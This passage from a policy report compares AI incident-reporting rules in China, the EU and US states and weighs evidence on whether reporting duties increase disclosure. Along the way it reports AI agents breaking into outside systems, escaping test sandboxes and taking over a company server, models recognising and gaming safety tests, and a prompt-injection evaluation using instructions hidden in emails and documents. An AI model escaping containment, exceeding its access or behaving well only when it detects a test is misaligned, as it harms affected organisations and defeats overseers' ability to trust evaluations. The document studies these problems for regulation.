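SB 53 has no blanket exclusion for internal testing. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's form to record whether an incident involved a model's internal use. But one of the legislature's findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, and a company's lawyers could cite it to argue that internal testing is not covered.

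None of the three laws would have required a report from Hugging Face, because they place the duty on the developer.

### The rules side by side

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: cyber incidents | Harm to networks or data above set thresholds | 4 hours; 1 hour if critical infrastructure is involved | Provincial CAC office; for critical infrastructure, its protection authority and the police | Confidential, with separate notices to people whose data leaked | 2 million yuan for most companies; 10 million in the top tier |
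| China: vulnerabilities | Any flaw in a company's own product | 2 days | MIIT | Users learn of the risk and the remedy | 500,000 yuan when the rules came out |
| EU: Article 73 | Death or other serious harm from a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Usually the national market surveillance authority | Confidential unless an authority issues or orders a warning | Largely up to national law |
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Serious incident with one of the most capable models; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Confidential | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
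| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Flaw under attack, or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National emergency team and ENISA | Affected users learn of it | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, from December 2027 |
| California | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, with a yearly anonymous summary | $1 million |
| New York and Illinois | Same as California | 72 hours | New York: Department of Financial Services; Illinois: emergency agency and attorney general | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million |

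The EU's percentage fines are capped at whichever amount is higher. None of these rules requires a company to publish its incident report. KQED noted that nobody can say how often unreleased models have got out at companies that didn't disclose it.

### From the hour of discovery

Suppose that every duty applied and that the companies learned what they needed to know at 9:00 on Monday 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

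| Time since discovery | Falls on | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Monday, 10:00 | China: report, if critical infrastructure is involved |
| 4 hours | Monday, 13:00 | China: report from any other network operator |
| 24 hours | Tuesday 21 July, 9:00 | EU: early warning of a flaw under attack. US states: notice of any imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 2 days | Wednesday 22 July | China: report on a product flaw to MIIT |
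| 72 hours | Thursday 23 July, 9:00 | New York and Illinois: incident report. EU: fuller notification of the flaw |
| 5 days | Saturday 25 July | EU Code: report on a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 15 days | Tuesday 4 August | California: incident report. EU Code: report on serious harm to property |
| After the repair | Depends on the case | EU: final report on the flaw within 14 days of a remedy. China: final incident report within 30 days. EU Code: final report within 60 days |

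OpenAI told Hugging Face on the Monday and the public on the Tuesday, ahead of most of these deadlines. KQED reported that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened.

The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. If the law counted the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Even a one-hour deadline would have produced no report of Anthropic's January incident until August, because the company hadn't yet found it.

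### Near misses

The 5 July takeover is a strong argument for making companies report near misses. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the damage stayed inside the company's network. A report might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's staff had the facts and still resumed testing two days later. But a regulator could have asked whether the repairs were sufficient and warned other laboratories. Anthropic might then have started searching its records more than two weeks earlier.

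It would be difficult to avoid a flood of reports about agents that try something odd and fail. Arnold and Llerena suggest choosing events by how much they would teach the government or the public about the risks. These would include unexpected events, signs of dangerous capabilities and failures of safety measures. The aim is sensible, but a company with 72 hours to decide would struggle to apply such a vague legal test. China could use a more concrete trigger, such as an agent gaining access that its developer had denied it.

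OpenAI has proposed a narrower trigger. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. The word "could" means that some near misses would be covered. The 5 July takeover might still not be, because the server belonged to OpenAI.

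### Internal testing

Exempting tests makes some sense, because tests are meant to find failures and a company shouldn't have to report every one it finds. But OpenAI's July break-in and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, so under such an exemption none of them would have had to be reported. A better rule would exempt only what a model does inside the test environment and require a report when the model gets out.

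Drafters would also have to decide who reports when an outside body runs the test. Irregular built the test environments that Claude got out of, and a government institute ran the test in the UK case. Chinese developers face the same problem. The Straits Times reported that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at the same UK institute. Making both the developer and the tester responsible, and letting one report satisfy both duties, would avoid incidents going unreported because each left it to the other.

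China's current incident rules put the duty to report largely on the victim. Whoever ran the test, that duty can't rest on the victim alone, because victims don't always notice a break-in. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the organisations that Claude broke into didn't.

### Loss of control without injury

In joint guidelines from May 2026, China's regulators already listed "operational loss of control" among the dangers of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. A reporting law would need to define loss of control more exactly. If drafters reused the thresholds for cyber incidents, they would repeat the weakness of the American state laws, which count a loss of control only once somebody is hurt.

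On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in response to alarm over rogue AI, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that the state must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

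China could require reports of incidents that injure no one and keep the burden small by scaling the report to the seriousness of the event. A developer whose model reached an outside system would send a short notice within hours and a full account after the emergency. If the model escaped but stayed inside the company's systems, an entry in a regular summary might be enough, unless it had taken over a server or switched off monitoring. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to send its first notice by 5 July.

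## Do reporting duties lead companies to disclose more?

Laws that require companies to disclose data breaches have revealed breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Nobody has shown the same for AI yet, and California's AI law is less than a year old. The best studies are about stolen data, software flaws and air traffic control. These studies suggest that reporting duties work when companies can tell when they must report and expect to be caught if they don't.

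### What Chinese developers publish now

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted how often Chinese developers publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Reuters reported on the count in October 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the Reuters story.

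| What the researchers found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that specific model, but not available at launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result that matched the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The two middle rows come from subtracting the published totals. A result counted among the 31 successes only if it was public and belonged to an identifiable model, so a general statement about a company's safety work wasn't enough.

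Each release counts once, however many people use it. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, so the total very probably includes many small or specialised versions of the same models. A company that published thorough results for its flagship and none for nine smaller versions would score 10%. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety results. The share with published results might be higher if the count covered only recent flagships.

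The count also doesn't measure how much testing companies do in private. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to assess its safety and file the assessment with the CAC. Guidance that TC260 issued in 2024 told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and make sure their models give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. These tests deal mainly with illegal or harmful content, and the results go to officials, so a model could pass them all and still be one of the 813.

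So Chinese developers already tell the state a fair amount before launch, but they tell the public very little. If Wang meant publishing safety risks when he spoke of disclosing them, the new duty would change current practice more than another confidential filing would.

### Voluntary promises and outside tests

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance, the AIIA. They promised to test their models for dangerous weaknesses, protect data and be more open about how their models work. Z.ai had also signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul that May, but it missed the February 2025 deadline they set for each company to publish a safety framework.

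American companies have broken promises too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine leading developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger thresholds, KQED reported. Companies can drop voluntary promises that become expensive, which is a good reason to put the important ones into law.

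Outside tests could show whether companies keep their word, but China has few regular ones. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, checked whether three Chinese organisations had kept up their safety benchmarks. CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, had updated its tests the most reliably, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models, including in a July 2025 round covering 15 models from three companies, but it anonymises most of the results. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it prevents users from learning which models to avoid.

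Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. Z.ai published no agent security results for GLM-5.2, but the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, ran its own tests. It hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination. The hidden text that hijacks the AI travel agent works in much the same way. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but it described its method in enough detail for others to check.

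Published test results are also becoming less informative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports an independent laboratory's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a likely test can score well and still cause trouble in use, which incident reports would show.

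### California's first year

California's SB 53 is the closest thing to an experiment with a reporting duty made for AI. The state explains on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, which links to the reporting portal, that it didn't rely on voluntary reporting because some developers' reports weren't consistent or detailed enough to protect the public.

California doesn't appear to have published how many incident reports it has received. The Office of Emergency Services will start producing its yearly summaries in 2027, according to LAist. At the legislative hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported. A published total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious enough to report had happened or that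 companies were reading the definition narrowly.

The public learned about the summer's break-ins by other routes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced incidents themselves, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law, saying it was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

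A state agency nevertheless recommended in November that California expand incident reporting and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This press release refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The release is political and spends a paragraph attacking President Trump, but the agency had consulted the office that receives the reports. There would be less reason to expand the duty within a year if that office were getting useful accounts of such escapes.

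California's experience so far is mainly evidence that a narrow definition produces little information. It doesn't show whether companies would obey a broader one.

### What breach and vulnerability disclosure changed

KQED contrasted SB 53 with another Californian law that requires hacked companies to tell people their data has leaked. That law took effect in 2003 and was the first of its kind in the United States. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that collected data on consumers, told about 35,000 people in California that criminals had obtained their personal records. No other state required it to send such notices. After newspapers covered the story and attorneys general in other states complained, it notified roughly 110,000 more people elsewhere.

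The ChoicePoint case is unusually clear evidence that a duty can change what a company discloses, because the company treated victims of the same theft differently depending on the law where they lived. The case also shows how much the press and other officials contributed to disclosure.

Other states copied California's law in different years, which let researchers compare them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest but plausible, since a warning helps only people who act on it, and a thief may already have used the data.

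Publishing flaws has a larger measured effect on the companies that must fix them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers of open-source software released patches faster than other makers.

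These studies mostly measure the effects of public disclosure. Under most of the AI duties in the EU and the US states, as with the incident reporting Wang described, companies report to officials in confidence. Unless officials act on them, confidential reports may not bring the same benefits as breach notices and published flaws.

No study seems to have measured whether an AI reporting duty made companies disclose more. Research on AI incident reporting has so far concentrated on how to design reporting systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine safety-critical industries for lessons about who should report what. In the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting early can lock in bad rules but waiting for evidence leaves people exposed to harm, and they see reporting as a way to produce that evidence.

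### Fear of liability

A company that reports a failure gives officials, and perhaps victims' lawyers, evidence for a case against it. If it expects to be punished for what it reports, it may say nothing, or stop looking for problems it would have to report.

Companies seem to hide the worse news. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares cyberattacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and about 3.6% in the month when a concealed one came to light. The researchers attribute the difference to managers withholding the more severe attacks, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment. The sample can't include attacks that nobody uncovered, so the full extent of concealment is unknown.

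Danish air traffic control shows how much leniency can increase reporting. Until 2001, controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment. A new law required them to report but protected them from prosecution and discipline if they did so within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, or drug or alcohol abuse. It also kept the reports confidential. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Nørbjerg (2003), who worked for the Danish service. The increase came from controllers reporting mistakes they used to keep to themselves.

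Denmark introduced the duty to report, the protection from punishment and the confidentiality together, so we can't tell which mattered most. The reports also came from individuals, who had little to gain from hiding a mistake once they were safe from punishment, while an AI company would still worry about its customers and its share price.

China's cyber incident measures already let officials reduce or waive penalties for companies that report on time, but companies can't count on leniency. Drafters could make the protection automatic for a near miss reported promptly, and withdraw it from a company that lied or had ignored an earlier warning. They could also stop victims from using the report in court but let them prove the same facts with other evidence. Removing all liability would be a mistake, because a company that can escape every penalty by reporting a failure has less reason to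 prevent it.

### Reports that users never see

Confidential reports are a poor substitute for warnings. In California, incident reports go, possibly redacted, to legislators and the governor but not to the public (CalMatters, 2025). Suppose a developer tells the state that its agents sometimes ignore a stop command. A hospital using those agents may never learn of the problem, even though it could have added its own off switch within a day.

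There is still a good case for keeping reports confidential. A company will usually give a fuller account to an official who can keep it private than to the public. The Danish controllers reported much more once they knew their names wouldn't appear in a newspaper. Officials can then warn the people at risk without identifying the company or revealing how to cause the failure.

Anonymous summaries of companies' reports help affected operators only if officials send them quickly. An annual summary would reach an affected hospital months late. Anonymity is also weak because so few companies build frontier models that specialists could often guess which one a summary described. A better rule would split each report into a confidential technical account and a short warning, which officials would have to send to affected operators within days unless they could justify a delay.

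### Publication that helps attackers

Publishing a software flaw helps attackers find it. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) examined attacks on flaws before and after publication. When a maker released a patch for a flaw that had been secret, attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined. Attackers can work out the flaw from what the patch changed, and they target people who haven't installed the patch.

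This argument is more about the timing and detail of disclosure than a case for permanent secrecy. An AI law could require an immediate warning, as Z.ai's disclosure ledger gives for most of its flaws, and delay the technical details until most users have a fix.

Staged publication works less well when a flaw has no reliable fix or when old copies of an open-weight model stay in use, because the dangerous details might have to remain private for years. It also does not prevent misuse by the agency that receives the first report, which is a serious concern in China given the evidence that intelligence bodies can see reported flaws.

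A developer of an open-weight model can add an evaluation stage before releasing the weights, while it can still fix a problem in every copy. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for just two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

### Costs for small and open-weight developers

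Reporting has fixed costs. A company needs logs, someone on call who can recognise an incident, and a lawyer who knows the deadlines. Suppose these cost 3 million yuan a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in 10 billion yuan, but 10% for a start-up that takes in 30 million. The start-up might reasonably decide not to release its model.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law set the threshold for large developers at $500 million. It also encourages but does not require companies to report critical incidents with less powerful models, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

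But a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Z.ai's revenue in 2024 was about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among the models Z.ai tested, on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai's revenue has probably grown a lot since 2024, but a Chinese law with California's revenue threshold could still place its heaviest duties on a large company with a harmless chatbot and exempt a smaller one with a very capable model from them.

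It would make more sense to use a model's capabilities to decide who must report, and a company's size to decide how much paperwork it faces. A small developer could send a one-page notice and get help from officials with the investigation. The developer of an open-weight model should have to report what it finds in its own tests or hears from users, but not failures at thousands of companies it has never heard of, since only the companies running the model can report those.

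### What would work in China

Leniency should carry over to China fairly well, because it depends mainly on officials keeping their word. Regulators could publish the conditions for leniency in advance and apply them consistently. Clear reporting triggers, short first notices and lighter paperwork for small companies don't depend on a particular political system either.

The benefits of publication are less certain. ChoicePoint notified people outside California because journalists and officials in other states made it embarrassing not to. Chinese users can sue over leaks of personal information, and prosecutors can bring cases on behalf of many victims. State television also exposes companies in a consumer programme every 15 March, sometimes to great effect. But the state controls the broadcaster and censors can remove awkward stories, so a company with powerful friends has less to fear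 from the press than it would in California.

Independent researchers also have less freedom, because the 2021 regulations limit when they may publish a flaw and whom they may tell abroad. Foreign researchers can test China's open-weight models, but they can't see what happens on a company's own servers. Z.ai and MiniMax face some pressure from the stock market, because they have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and their investors have reason to punish concealment.

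Because fewer outsiders can expose a hidden incident, Chinese regulators would have to do more of the checking themselves. They could inspect logs without warning, compare developers' reports with their customers' reports, and protect employees who reveal unreported incidents.
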